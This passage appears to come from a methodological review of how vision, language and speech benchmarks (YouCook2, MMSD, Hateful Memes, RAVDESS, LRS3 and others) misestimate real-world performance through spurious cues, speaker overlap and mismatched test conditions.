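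A test on a published video also usually gives the system the entire recording, including how the task turned out. COIN's method adds up evidence across the whole video to identify the task, then discounts steps that belong to other tasks. This raised one detector's score for locating steps from 7.8% to 9.3% under the strictest criterion. Zhou and colleagues' model reads each video both forwards and backwards, and it scored 9% higher, in relative terms, than simpler versions, including one that read only forwards. An assistant has to give advice before the task is finished, so it can't use either method in full.

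### Frying bacon in both kinds of footage

In one YouCook2 video, someone makes a BLT sandwich in eight steps. The annotator described one step as "cook bacon until crispy then drain on paper towel". Bacon takes several minutes to fry, but an editor can cut from raw strips to brown ones, and the average step in YouCook2 lasts only 20 seconds. The annotator could write "crispy" after seeing the finished bacon and hearing what the presenter said about it. In HowTo100M, the same video would have no annotator's description. The dataset would divide the frying into clips of about four seconds and label each with whatever the presenter was saying, which might be about the tomatoes.

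Ohkawa and colleagues collected footage that is much closer to home use. They asked 44 people to cook YouCook2 recipes in their own kitchens while wearing head-mounted cameras. The dataset, EgoYC2, contains 226 videos. A captioning model trained only on YouCook2's web videos did very poorly on them. The average step lasts 103 seconds, about five times as long as in YouCook2. Part of that difference comes from the labelling, because participants signalled when they moved to the next step, so each step includes time spent waiting and searching for utensils. Average video length is a fairer comparison, and it roughly doubled, from 5.3 minutes in YouCook2 to 11.6 minutes in EgoYC2.

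These participants were also better prepared than many home cooks. They had been told to learn the recipe beforehand, could watch the original video, and had the current step on a screen beside them. An unprepared cook might put the bacon into a pan that is too small. Steam and a hand hide the strips for much of the time, and the cook walks away to find a plate. After four minutes, the cook asks whether the bacon is done. In YouCook2, "crispy" was part of the label, but here the assistant has to judge whether the bacon is crispy, before the paper towel appears and shows that the frying is over.

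### Two studies of people following mismatched videos

Two studies from 2026 measured how much it matters when the setting in an instructional video differs from the viewer's. Both tested people following videos, not how well a model understands the videos.

*Substantial, Decomposable, and Invisible* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which beginners applied a tourniquet and a pressure dressing to a mannequin and made a pinwheel sandwich and a mug cake. In the first, 16 people did each task twice, once with a popular YouTube video and once with a first-person recording the researchers made in the same room with the same objects. With the matched recording, quality was 11.1% higher, people took 15.5% less time, and they rated the workload 21.1% lower.

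Those figures reflect differences in procedure as well as setting. The matched recordings followed the printed instructions exactly, while the YouTube videos showed somewhat different procedures, and the graders scored people on the printed steps. Some of the gain in quality probably came from seeing the right steps in the right order.

The second experiment removed that problem by keeping the steps the same and changing one aspect of the matched video at a time. Forty new participants took part, eight for each version. Quality fell by 9.8% when the objects started in a different position or condition, and by 7.4% when the surroundings differed. A different viewpoint lowered it by 6.5% and different-looking objects by 4.5%, but neither drop was statistically significant. People were 24% to 42% slower with the mismatched versions, but these differences were not statistically significant either.

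Participants rated the mismatched videos about as highly as the matched one, and Li and colleagues conclude that viewers do not notice the downside of the mismatch. The ratings are weak evidence for this, because with eight people per version the experiment could reliably detect only large differences, and the team did not directly test whether people had noticed the mismatch.

In *Generative Tutorial*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared YouTube clips with images and videos that AI models generated from a view of the user's own table. Each of 24 people wore a headset and did two tasks with each kind of guidance. The written steps were identical in both conditions, so this comparison is cleaner than Li and colleagues' first experiment. Average quality was 92.8 out of 100 with the generated guidance and 86.6 with the YouTube clips. Adjusted for task and order, the difference was 7.0 points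 (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 11.5).

The generated demonstrations did not clearly save time. On one of the four tasks, setting a dinner table, people did better with the YouTube clips (91.0 against 84.0), although the study was too small to establish effects for single tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that a table setting follows a convention, so a generic demonstration conveys it well and a generated one mainly adds chances for error.

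Together the studies make it likely that a mismatched setting modestly reduces the quality of people's work, at least in short laboratory tasks. They are not fully independent, since both come from the University of Michigan and share an author. Their percentages also can't tell us how much accuracy a model loses when it moves from web video to a home kitchen, because people already know that a spoon of a different colour is still a spoon, and a model may handle such changes better or worse than they do.

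### Uses that the datasets represent well

The datasets are a good match for products that take published how-to videos as input, and search is the clearest case. Miech and colleagues trained a model to place sentences and clips in a shared numerical space, so that a written query retrieves the closest clips, and tested it on YouCook2. A company searching an archive of online cooking videos will handle the same kinds of edited shots and third-person views.

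Such videos are also good test data for systems that summarise them. The method in *What You Say Is What You Show* detects where the narration describes the action on screen, which can help software cut a long video down to its necessary steps. The software has to remove greetings and digressions, so a test set should contain them. The software also has the complete video from the start.

Even for search, a benchmark score does not measure everything users need. YouCook2's annotators wrote captions after watching the clips, while a person searching has not seen the clip and may type a question about what went wrong. A correct result may also be less useful than the score suggests. A good search engine could reasonably return the YouTube videos used in both 2026 studies, but on average people did better work with guidance that matched their own setting.

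## How social-media datasets were collected, and what a platform receives

A platform's moderation software has to check whatever users upload. Researchers testing this software usually look for posts that are likely to be hateful, false or sarcastic rather than label a random sample of uploads, because nearly all of the sample would be irrelevant.

Researchers who build social-media datasets mainly search for a hashtag or keyword and treat it as the label, construct examples themselves, or collect posts about news events that attracted false claims. Each method can leave a spurious cue. People who add #sarcasm to a tweet may use more hashtags in general. Annotators who turn hateful memes into harmless ones may keep making the same kind of edit. If most posts about one storm are false, a model can learn to label any post that names the storm as false.

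### Hashtags as sarcasm labels

MMSD, released in 2019, contains 24,635 English tweets with images. Tweets were labelled sarcastic if they had a hashtag such as #sarcasm, and not sarcastic if they had none. This method takes little work, and it has an advantage over asking annotators because the writers know whether they were being sarcastic. But a missing hashtag is weak evidence that a tweet is not sarcastic, because people can be sarcastic without adding one.

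Other teams also chose their sincere tweets by hashtag. *A Survey on Automated Sarcasm Detection on Twitter* (2022) describes a dataset whose sincere tweets were chosen by tags such as #happy, #lucky, #sad and #angry. A model tested on it has to tell sarcasm from openly declared emotion, but many ordinary tweets are neither.

*#SarcasmDetection is soooo general! Towards a Domain-Independent Approach for Detecting Sarcasm* (2018) kept only tweets with #sarcasm at the end, because tweets with the hashtag in the middle were generally about sarcasm. It also dropped replies and tweets with links, in case the hashtag referred to something outside the tweet, and dropped retweets to avoid duplicates. These steps make the labels more reliable, but a platform still receives replies, retweets and tweets with links.

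Scores can depend heavily on who supplied the labels. *A Survey of Multimodal Sarcasm Detection* (Farabi, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2024) reports that one method was 84.2% accurate on Instagram posts labelled by hashtag and 71.5% accurate on a smaller set labelled by people. Some of that gap may be because the smaller set provides less training data.

### What MMSD2.0 corrected

*MMSD2.0* found that sarcastic tweets contained more than one hashtag word on average, while non-sarcastic tweets contained fewer than one. MMSD stores emoji as code words, and 80.7% of the distinct emoji occurred in only one of the two classes. That figure probably overstates how well emoji predict the class, because an emoji that occurs once in the whole dataset can appear in only one class.

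The team deleted all hashtag and emoji words, then hired people to recheck every tweet labelled "not sarcastic", which was over half the dataset. The recheck changed the labels of about 1,090 of these 14,075 tweets (8%) to sarcastic. Nobody rechecked the tweets labelled sarcastic, so a tweet whose only sign of sarcasm was a deleted hashtag is still labelled sarcastic.

Deleting hashtags can also remove legitimate information. The paper's opening example is a tweet that expresses love for the city's traffic, ends with #traffic_jam and includes a picture of a traffic jam. A platform would receive that hashtag, and a system could reasonably use it.

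| Model | Input | Accuracy on MMSD | Accuracy on MMSD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Text | 94.0% | 79.7% |
| Bi-LSTM | Text | 81.9% | 72.5% |
| ViT | Image | 67.8% | 72.0% |
| Att-BERT | Both | 86.1% | 80.0% |
| CMGCN | Both | 86.5% | 79.8% |
| HKE | Both | 87.4% | 76.5% |
| Multi-view CLIP (the team's own) | Both | 88.3% | 85.6% |

On MMSD, the language model RoBERTa, given only the text, beat every system that also received the image. It scored 14 points lower on the corrected version, which deleted words from the text and changed labels. ViT, which receives only the image, scored four points higher. Deleting words cannot explain that gain, so the new labels are a more likely cause.

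The ranking of the multimodal systems also changed. Of the three earlier systems, HKE was the best on MMSD and the worst on MMSD2.0. The team thinks that HKE and CMGCN, which both build graphs of related words, relied on the hashtags and emoji. The reversal is evidence that MMSD gave a misleading ranking as well as inflated scores. The team made both corrections at once, so it's unclear which one caused the reversal. Differences in set-up could also have contributed, because the team took most of the MMSD scores from an earlier paper.

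RoBERTa's 94% is less certain because *Debiasing Multimodal Sarcasm Detection with Contrastive Learning* (Jia, Xie and Jing, 2023) reports 85.5% for text-only RoBERTa on MMSD, which is below the best earlier multimodal systems. The two teams may have handled hashtags and emoji differently, but that is a guess. The simpler text models also lost 7 to 9 points on MMSD2.0, so the cues clearly mattered, though exactly how much is uncertain.

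Jia and colleagues also tested whether models respond to a change in meaning. Annotators edited 400 MMSD test texts as little as possible to flip the correct label, for example by replacing "love" with "hate", and left the images unchanged. CMGCN's accuracy fell from 87.6% to 34.3%. If the edits had changed none of its predictions, it would have scored about 12%, assuming it had been as accurate on the original versions of these tweets as on the full test set. The higher score suggests that some of the edits did change its predictions.

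The test is deliberately harsh. ViT receives only the unchanged image, so it must repeat its old answer, which is now wrong wherever it used to be right, and it scored 22%. A low score therefore shows that a model relies on something the edit left in place, which could be the image or particular words.

### MMSD3.0 and its generated examples

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) did not use hashtags as labels in *MMSD3.0*. They took tweets without any specific hashtag, added Amazon reviews, and required two to four images per post. Nine graduate students labelled the posts, with two students on each. The dataset has 10,833 examples and keeps the emoji. Its texts average about 31 words, compared with about 15 in MMSD.

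Zhao and colleagues included the reviews to cover material from outside Twitter. But they pooled the two sources before splitting the data, so models are trained on both and the scores do not measure transfer from one site to the other. If sarcasm is more common on one site, a model that can recognise the site can also use it as a cue for sarcasm.

The generated text is more questionable. Zhao and colleagues gave the images from 1,444 real posts to the AI model Qwen2.5-VL-32B. It wrote three sarcastic texts for each, and GPT-4o picked the best one. All 1,444 results are labelled "sarcastic" and make up about a third of the dataset's sarcastic examples. A model can therefore score higher by recognising machine-written prose.

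Zhao and colleagues' system scored 98.5% on the generated test examples and 83.3% on the real ones. They attribute the gap to the complexity of real posts. The shortcut could also have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o, which had no training on the dataset, also scored higher on generated examples (82.6%) than on real ones (71.3%). The generated sarcasm may be more obvious. The generated examples are also all sarcastic, so a model that answers "sarcastic" too readily does well on them.

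The generated examples raised the overall scores of the five trained multimodal systems by about two points each and did not change their ranking.

### Memes rebuilt to need both text and image

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) introduced a dataset in which neither the text nor the image alone should be enough to tell whether a meme is hateful. The researchers started with over a million images from public social-media groups in the United States, and had 162,000 left after removing duplicates and non-memes. Annotators then discarded memes that were not in English or that contained material such as nudity or calls to violence. They also discarded memes with slurs, because a model could catch those from the text alone. This left about 46,000 memes.

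For each of these memes, annotators searched Getty Images for a stock photograph that preserved the meme's meaning, and placed the original text over it. They dropped the meme if they found no suitable photograph. The new images solved a licensing problem and removed visual traces of the different tools people use to make memes.

Whenever annotators judged a rebuilt meme hateful, they tried to make "benign confounders", versions with the image or text changed just enough to make the meme harmless. Kiela and colleagues illustrate this with a meme that is mean rather than hateful, which puts the words "love the way you smell today" over a picture of a skunk. Replacing the skunk with roses makes it harmless, and so does keeping the skunk and changing the text to a remark about how skunks smell. A model that uses only the text classifies the skunk and rose versions the same way, so it must get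 one wrong.

In the original test set, 40% of memes are hateful only when their text and image are combined, 10% are hateful through text or image alone, 40% are harmless confounders and 10% are other harmless memes. That averages one confounder for each meme in the first group, but it takes two to keep a model from relying on either the text or the image alone. This may partly explain why a text-only model still reached 62.8% accuracy. The best multimodal baseline reached 69.5%, and trained annotators reached 84.7%.

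The confounders also introduced a cue. *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) reports that annotators made most of the hateful memes harmless just by writing a caption that described the image. A caption that matches its image is therefore a sign that the meme is harmless, and a model can use this cue without being able to recognise hate.

More than 3,300 people entered the competition based on this dataset, and Meta AI lists Ron Zhu as the winner. Part of Zhu's entry, described in *Enhance Multimodal Transformer With External Label And In-Domain Pretrain* (Zhu, 2020), used the match between caption and picture. One of its models, UNITER, came with a component already trained to judge whether a text matches an image. Developers often replace such a component with an untrained classifier, but Zhu kept it and relabeled its outputs, so that "match" became "benign" and "no match"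 became "hateful".

This raised UNITER's AUROC on validation data from 0.765 to 0.778. (AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random hateful meme above a random harmless one.) Accuracy was also high from the start of training. Zhu justified the step by citing the nature of memes and did not mention the confounders, so the connection to the construction process is an inference, though well supported.

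The gain was also small. The complete entry combined four types of model, added labels for people's race and gender and for things identified by a web image search, and reached 0.845. The matching component explains little of that score, although the other models may have learned the same pattern from the training data. The rule would often fail on a platform, because many harmless jokes depend on a mismatch, as in the tweet about loving traffic.

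According to *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020), the competition's new final test set included confounders that the organisers had chosen with the help of one model, VisualBERT. In the matching validation set, the confounders were ones that VisualBERT got wrong. Choosing them this way lowers VisualBERT's score by design, and probably the scores of similar models, so the final ranking partly depends on which model the organisers picked.

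### Posts collected around events

Research on false news often uses two older datasets, which Wu (2026) describes in *Focus on What You Need*. The Twitter set has 15,991 text-image pairs about real-world events, labelled as fake or real. The Weibo set has 13,272 Chinese text-image pairs, labelled as rumour or non-rumour.

Suppose such a dataset contains 300 posts about one flood, 280 of which share the same faked photograph of a shark in a street. If developers split the posts at random, nearly every test post about the flood has a close copy in the training set, and a model can score well by remembering the photograph. As with speakers in emotion datasets, the remedy is to keep all posts about an event in the same set.

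Wu reports accuracies of 92.7% on the Twitter set and 93.6% on the Weibo set. Wu divided the data into 80% training, 10% validation and 10% test, but does not say whether posts about the same event were kept in the same subset. If they were not, the scores estimate accuracy on further posts about events in the training data, whereas a platform has to judge claims about events that have just happened.

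### What reaches a platform

Half of the memes in the Hateful Memes test set are hateful, and about 40% of the tweets in MMSD are sarcastic. Violations are much rarer on most platforms, so a larger share of alarms would be false there, as with the anger detector on phone calls.

Platforms also have to read text from images. Kiela and colleagues supplied the exact words of each meme, and they list avoiding reading errors as an advantage of rebuilding the memes. In MMSD3.0, over 65% of images contain text that software can detect, and the score of Zhao and colleagues' system fell from 85.2% to 82.0% when they removed this text from its input. A screenshot that users have cropped and compressed several times will be harder to read than a clean caption, and a system that misreads one word can miss an insult.

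Removing duplicates changes what an average score measures. Kiela and colleagues count each meme once, but a platform may receive a popular meme thousands of times and repeat the same mistake on every copy. Reposts can also make moderation easier, since a person can judge the meme once and software can apply that decision to later copies.

MMSD and the Hateful Memes Challenge are limited to English, so their scores do not show how accurate a system is in other languages. Deleted posts are also missing. A platform's software can check a post before any moderator sees it, but researchers who collect posts weeks later get only those that nobody has removed, which probably include fewer of the worst ones.

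Some differences make the test harder than the real task. Kiela and colleagues left out memes with slurs, but a platform receives these too, and a simple text filter could catch many of them. Kiela and colleagues designed the Challenge to test whether models can combine text and image, not to estimate error rates in moderation.

Adding ordinary memes to the dataset is not easy either. *The Hateful Memes Challenge Next Move* (2022) reports that one team searched Memotion, another meme collection, for extra training examples and found only 328 that suited the Challenge. Results on memes taken directly from sites such as Pinterest are therefore a useful check.

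### Old tweets in new papers

Zhu used a web image search instead of a fixed source such as Wikipedia because new memes can appear every few days or weeks. MMSD's tweets date from 2019 or earlier, but researchers still use them. Wu reports 92.3% on MMSD and 86.5% on MMSD2.0, alongside the results on the two rumour datasets.

Neither Wu nor Zhao and colleagues trained on older posts and tested on newer ones, so their results don't measure how quickly accuracy declines as slang and topics change. A platform could measure this by training a model on posts from before a certain date and testing it on posts from each later month. The two studies also provide little evidence of how well a system trained on one platform works on another, because Wu retrained the system separately for Twitter and Weibo.

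Continued use of MMSD also makes it hard to tell whether new systems benefit from the images. Wu concludes that the new system beats the strongest single-modality models, but the comparison leaves out RoBERTa, which scores 94.0% in the MMSD2.0 paper, higher than Wu's 92.3%. Zhao and colleagues do include RoBERTa's score, and their system beats it on MMSD by 0.05 percentage points, or about one test tweet. This comparison is inexact because their copy of MMSD has 2,373 test tweets and the MMSD2.0 paper's copy has 2,409. On MMSD2.0, their system and RoBERTa are 12 points apart.

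## Retesting models on unseen speakers and newly drawn test sets

Two studies from 2026 kept the task the same but changed the examples. One tested emotion recognition on unseen speakers, and the other tested audio-visual speech recognition on a newly drawn set of clips. Both found much lower scores, but the reason for the drop is less clear.

### Seven emotion recognisers on familiar and unfamiliar voices

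In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) audited seven configurations of speech-emotion models from five published papers, using three acted datasets: RAVDESS (24 speakers), the German EMO-DB (10 speakers) and SAVEE (four speakers). They trained and tested each configuration under two conditions. In the shared-speaker condition, they split the clips at random, so the same people appeared in the training and test data. In the speaker-independent condition, they kept every clip of the test speakers out of training, and repeated this with different test speakers until they had tested on every speaker.

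The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with shared speakers and then with unseen ones. The last three configurations come from a single paper and differ only in their final layers.

| Configuration | Altered copies of clips added | RAVDESS | EMO-DB | SAVEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen wav2vec2 | No | 84.7 → 70.8 | 96.8 → 89.9 | 84.4 → 58.8 |
| Recurrent network | No | 74.2 → 52.1 | 79.0 → 60.0 | 64.4 → 33.0 |
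| Vision transformer | No | 52.4 → 38.5 | 61.7 → 53.4 | 54.9 → 33.1 |
| EmoFormer | Yes | 91.5 → 55.2 | 93.4 → 64.2 | 89.1 → 29.6 |
| Convolutional network | Yes | 84.7 → 36.9 | 92.5 → 54.9 | 88.1 → 25.0 |
| Same, with LSTM layers | Yes | 83.1 → 41.0 | 91.7 → 55.4 | 84.4 → 24.8 |
| Same, with GRU layers | Yes | 82.2 → 38.2 | 92.3 → 53.0 | 83.3 → 28.5 |

All 21 scores fell. The smallest drop was 6.9 points, for frozen wav2vec2 on EMO-DB, and the largest was 63.1 points, for the convolutional network on SAVEE. Guessing among SAVEE's seven emotions would give about 14%.

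The split also changed which system scored highest. On RAVDESS, EmoFormer led with 91.5% when speakers were shared but fell to 55.2% on unseen speakers, while frozen wav2vec2 fell only from 84.7% to 70.8%. A customer who chose by the shared-speaker score would have picked the system that scored about 16 points lower on new voices. wav2vec2 is a speech model already trained on 960 hours of unlabelled recordings, and "frozen" means that the developers left it unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top. Baah-Mensah and Owusu suggest that the earlier training may have made it less sensitive to differences between voices, though they tested only one such model.

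Adding video of the face does not stop accuracy from falling on unseen speakers. Ibrahim, Ghoraba and Ghoraba (2026), in *Multimodal emotion recognition using hybrid deep feature fusion under speaker-independent evaluation*, report that an audio-visual system scored 95.8% on RAVDESS with a random split and 48.1% on unseen actors. On CREMA-D, which has more actors, its accuracy fell from 73.5% to 53.1%. The task is easier with fewer categories. Yakaew, Racharak and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight audio-visual sentiment analysis with dynamic mouth-state modeling and multimodal LLM benchmarking*, report 84.9% on six unseen RAVDESS actors, but their model only had to choose between negative, neutral and positive, and half of the test clips were negative.

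### What the drop measures

Baah-Mensah and Owusu conclude that recognising speakers, rather than emotions, accounts for most of the published performance on acted datasets. Their design can't support a claim that strong, because every actor in RAVDESS performs every emotion, so a model that recognised only the actor would have to guess the emotion. The models more likely learned how these particular actors sound when they perform anger or fear, which helps less with other speakers.

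When each person in a dataset has only one label, as in many medical datasets, a model can predict the label by recognising the speaker. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* makes this point. Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured the effect using interviews with 189 people, each classed as depressed or not. They built two training sets of 5,117 speech segments each and tested on the same 714 segments, which came from 38 people. One training set included other segments from those 38 people and the other did not. A fine-tuned wav2vec2 model scored 97.7% with the overlap and 58.7% without it. With the overlap, it could also identify which of the 38 people was speaking 91% of the time. This is stronger evidence of reliance on speaker identity than the emotion audit provides, because the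 test segments and the amount of training data stayed the same.

In the emotion audit, holding speakers out also left the models with fewer voices to learn from. SAVEE has four speakers, and the protocol holds one out for testing and reserves another for validation (deciding when to stop training), which would leave only two for training. A model trained on two people will probably perform poorly on a third, even if it hasn't memorised their individual voices.

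Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) show in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* how much a random split can understate the error rate on unseen people. They used smartphone motion data from 30 people who all did the same six activities, such as sitting and climbing stairs, so a model could not infer the activity from recognising the person. With data from two people, the error rate on an unseen person was 27%. With all 30, it was 9% when half of them were in the training set and about 7% when nearly all were. With a random split, the error rate was about 2% however many people they included. The gap between the two methods shrank from 25 points to between 5 and 7 as the number of people grew.

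The emotion audit partly fits this pattern, since every configuration lost the most on SAVEE. But every configuration lost less on EMO-DB, which has 10 speakers, than on RAVDESS, which has 24, so the number of speakers can't be the only factor.

Altered copies of clips are another likely cause. Developers often enlarge a training set by augmentation, adding versions of each clip with background noise or a different pitch or speed. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) warns that augmenting before splitting the data can put variants of training clips in the test set. Baah-Mensah and Owusu reproduced this mistake in the shared-speaker condition for EmoFormer and the three convolutional networks, because the original papers had made it. In the speaker-independent condition, they augmented only the training data and tested on clean recordings.

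On RAVDESS, these four configurations lost 36 to 48 points, while those without augmented copies lost 14 to 22. The ranges don't overlap on the other two datasets either. The configurations differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, the recurrent network, which also learned only from the emotion recordings but without augmentation, lost 22 points on RAVDESS. Some of the largest drops probably reflect the loss of near-copies rather than the change of speaker.

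EmoFormer's result on a fourth dataset, EARS, supports this reading. It lost 30.9 points there, and because EARS has 107 speakers, Baah-Mensah and Owusu take this as evidence that the collapse is not limited to small datasets. They used 749 clips, which is exactly seven per speaker, and there are seven emotions, so each speaker probably has one clip per emotion. If so, every other recording of a test speaker has a different label from the test clip. A model that remembered a speaker's label from training would get the test clip wrong, but one that remembered an altered copy of that clip would get it right. Repeating the audit with the data split before augmentation, and with the same number of training speakers in both conditions, would separate these causes.

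Researchers have also disagreed about which split to trust. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), Little argues that removing all of a person's data from the training set may remove a critical part of the pattern, so the model learns too little and looks worse than it should. Varoquaux replies, and Saeb's team agrees, that the intended use should determine the split, so a tool that will diagnose new patients needs to be tested on new patients.

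By that argument, the speaker-independent score is the better guide for a call centre, whatever causes the gap, because most callers' voices will be new to the system. But the model that scored 25% on SAVEE was trained on two or three voices, and a developer with recordings of hundreds of people could expect a higher score.

Even a speaker-independent average can hide large differences between people. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) reports each speaker's recall, averaged across emotions. A model that performed well overall had recall above 0.75 for fewer than 10% of speakers and above 0.5 for about 60%.

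### A new test set for audio-visual speech recognition

In speech recognition, large drops have also occurred where the original test already used new speakers. LRS3, the main benchmark for systems that combine sound with lip movements, consists of TED and TEDx talks, and *Unified Speech Recognition* (2024) notes that its test speakers do not appear in its training set. The test set lasts less than an hour. Researchers score it by word error rate (WER):

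$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of words the system replaced with a wrong word, $D$ the number it left out, $I$ the number it added, and $N$ the number of words spoken.

Lin, Petridis and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing True Generalisability of Audio-Visual Speech Recognisers*, built a new test set called MV2LRS3 from MultiVSR, a large collection of YouTube videos. For each LRS3 test clip, they found the five most similar clips in MultiVSR and picked one at random. They compared clips on seven factors: the speaker's age, gender and skin tone, the sideways angle of the head, the amount of background noise, the length of the clip, and the speed of the speech. They repeated this selection five times and averaged the results.

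| Model | WER on LRS3 | WER on MV2LRS3 | WER on MV2LRS3, sound only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-AVSR | 0.77% | 16.5% | 15.3% |
| Whisper-Flamingo | 0.86% | 18.6% | 16.6% |
| Auto-AVSR | 0.95% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| USR | 1.10% | 21.5% | 21.0% |
| AV-HuBERT | 1.50% | 23.5% | 23.6% |

Every model had an error rate of at most 1.5% on LRS3 and at least 14.0% on the new clips. On a second matched set, about ten times as large, error rates ranged from 12.9% to 21.2%.

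Three of the five models did better on the new clips without the video, though only by 0.5 to 2 points. Video made almost no difference for AV-HuBERT and clearly helped only Auto-AVSR. Lin and colleagues used clean sound, which leaves lip movements little to add, so video may still help in a noisy room. But the result does show that a low audio-visual error rate on LRS3 is poor evidence that a system makes good use of the speaker's face elsewhere.

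Lin and colleagues also compared error rates for words that occur in the LRS3 test set and words that do not. Depending on the model, the rate was 3.0 to 11.4 percentage points higher for words outside the test set. These words are also rarer in general, so the difference does not prove that developers had tuned their models to the benchmark's vocabulary. Vocabulary also cannot explain most of the drop, because even the shared words had error rates between 8.5% and 19.0%, compared with at most 1.3% in LRS3.

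The exact vocabulary figures are doubtful, however. In the study's breakdown by type of error, replaced and omitted words together make up 5.9% to 8.7% of all words. For every model, this overall rate is lower than the rate for either group of words, when it should lie between the two. The breakdown fits the main results better than the vocabulary figures do, since its totals are within about two points of the overall error rates.

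### Whether the ranking survived

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 when they are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. Llama-AVSR went from first on LRS3 to second on MV2LRS3, Whisper-Flamingo from second to third, and Auto-AVSR from third to first. USR and AV-HuBERT stayed fourth and fifth. The squared differences are 1, 1, 4, 0 and 0, which add up to 6, so

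$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{5 \times 24} = 0.7$$

The change in ranking comes entirely from Auto-AVSR. Without it, the other four models keep the same order and the correlation is 1. Auto-AVSR was trained on AVSpeech, a dataset drawn from the same YouTube videos as MultiVSR, so its training data may have included some of the test speakers and settings, an advantage Lin and colleagues acknowledge.

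Five models are too few to establish much, because two random orderings of five would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The LRS3 ranking was also fragile, since Llama-AVSR leads Whisper-Flamingo by about nine words out of 9,890. The five models ranked in the same order on the larger matched set as on MV2LRS3, but the larger set came from the same source and would give Auto-AVSR the same advantage.

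### What else may have made the new clips harder

Lin and colleagues name clip length as the main cause of the drop in performance. When they stopped matching on length and included clips of up to 20 seconds, Whisper-Flamingo's error rate fell from 18.6% to 9.9%. This shows that longer clips are easier for most of the models. But MV2LRS3 was matched to LRS3 on length, and the same models made very few errors on LRS3's short clips, so length alone cannot explain the difference in error rates between the two test sets.

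The matching did not rule out several possible causes. TED speakers usually give a prepared talk on a chosen topic, while YouTube videos also contain casual conversation and specialised subjects. Lin and colleagues mention accent, speaking style and partly hidden faces among the factors they did not match.

Results on an earlier test set suggest that such factors, or the way the team prepared the clips, matter a lot. For *Do VSR Models Generalize Beyond LRS3?*, Djilali, Narayan and colleagues (2023) built WildVSR by following LRS3's procedure but searching YouTube for material such as interviews and discussions. They did not match its clips to LRS3 on noise or length. A version of AV-HuBERT with the same 1.5% error rate on LRS3 had an error rate of 12.9% on WildVSR, roughly half its rate on the supposedly matched set.

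The transcripts are another source of uncertainty. The speech recogniser Whisper transcribed MV2LRS3, and a manual check of one hour found an error rate of 2.3%. That is far too low to explain the drop, but higher than any model's error rate on LRS3. Using Whisper's transcripts could also favour models that learned from Whisper, since they may repeat its mistakes.

How the team cut the videos may matter more. For AV-HuBERT, USR and Whisper-Flamingo, added words made up about 60% of the errors. Lin and colleagues think these models invent words when they lack context. But the team split the videos at punctuation marks in machine-generated transcripts, and a slightly late cut would include the start of the next sentence. A model that transcribed those extra words correctly would be marked wrong.

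This is a conjecture, and it can't explain all the added words, because Auto-AVSR added fewer than half as many on the same clips. But the ranking changes if only replaced and omitted words count as errors: Whisper-Flamingo comes first with 5.9%, and Auto-AVSR drops to fourth with 8.1%. Listening to a sample of the clips would show how often the cuts are wrong.

Matching can also introduce bias. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found this in the ImageNet retest by Recht and colleagues. Recht's team had matched new photographs to the old ones by how often annotators picked them as examples of their class. Because only about ten annotators judged each photograph, some hard photographs were picked often by chance. The pool of new photographs contained more hard ones than ImageNet did, so more of these chance selections entered the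 new test set.

When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 annotators judge each photograph, the average pick rate was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for the new set. They estimate that, after correcting for this, only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remain unexplained. A similar mismatch could affect MV2LRS3, where software estimated noise, head angle and age. If YouTube clips are generally noisier than TED talks, a YouTube clip that the software rates as quiet as a TED clip is probably a little noisier than its rating.

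### Why the slope was so steep

Researchers who retest models often summarise their results as the slope of a line that relates old scores to new ones. Recht and colleagues found a slope of about 1.1 for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points, but the models' ranking hardly changed. For lip-reading without sound, Djilali and colleagues found a slope of 1.31 and a similarly stable ranking, although the best model's error rate rose from 19.1% to 38.6%.

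Lin and colleagues report a slope of 10.4. They interpret it as a sign that audio-visual systems are unusually sensitive to changes in the data, and conclude that years of work on LRS3 have produced adaptive overfitting. But adaptive overfitting should shrink gains on new data, giving a slope below 1. The slope is probably steep because LRS3 has almost no room left for improvement. All five error rates lie within 0.73 points of each other on LRS3 but span 9.5 points on MV2LRS3.

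Recht and colleagues describe a scale that allows for such crowding. They suppose that each example has a difficulty and each model a skill, and that the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them. If difficulty follows a normal distribution in both test sets, a model's two accuracies satisfy

$$\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_{\text{new}}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_{\text{orig}}) + v$$

where $\alpha$ is accuracy, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $u$ and $v$ are constants. Treating 1 minus WER as accuracy, a line fitted to the five speech models has a slope $u$ of about 1.1. This is only a rough check, because WER also counts added words. But it suggests that the new clips were harder for all five models to a similar degree, which does not require any unusual sensitivity. As with ImageNet, the slope cannot rule out overfitting that harmed all the models equally.

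A slope fitted to many models is also a poor guide to any one improvement. *Diffusion Large Language Models for Visual Speech Recognition* (2026) compares three lip-reading systems on LRS3 and WildVSR. VSP-LLM, which adds a large language model to AV-HuBERT, reduced the error rate from 28.6% to 25.4% on LRS3, but only from 51.7% to 51.6% on WildVSR. The paper's own method, which processes video with the same AV-HuBERT component, reached 21.9% on LRS3 and 46.1% on WildVSR. Testing on LRS3 alone would have suggested clear progress from both systems, but only the paper's method improved much on WildVSR.

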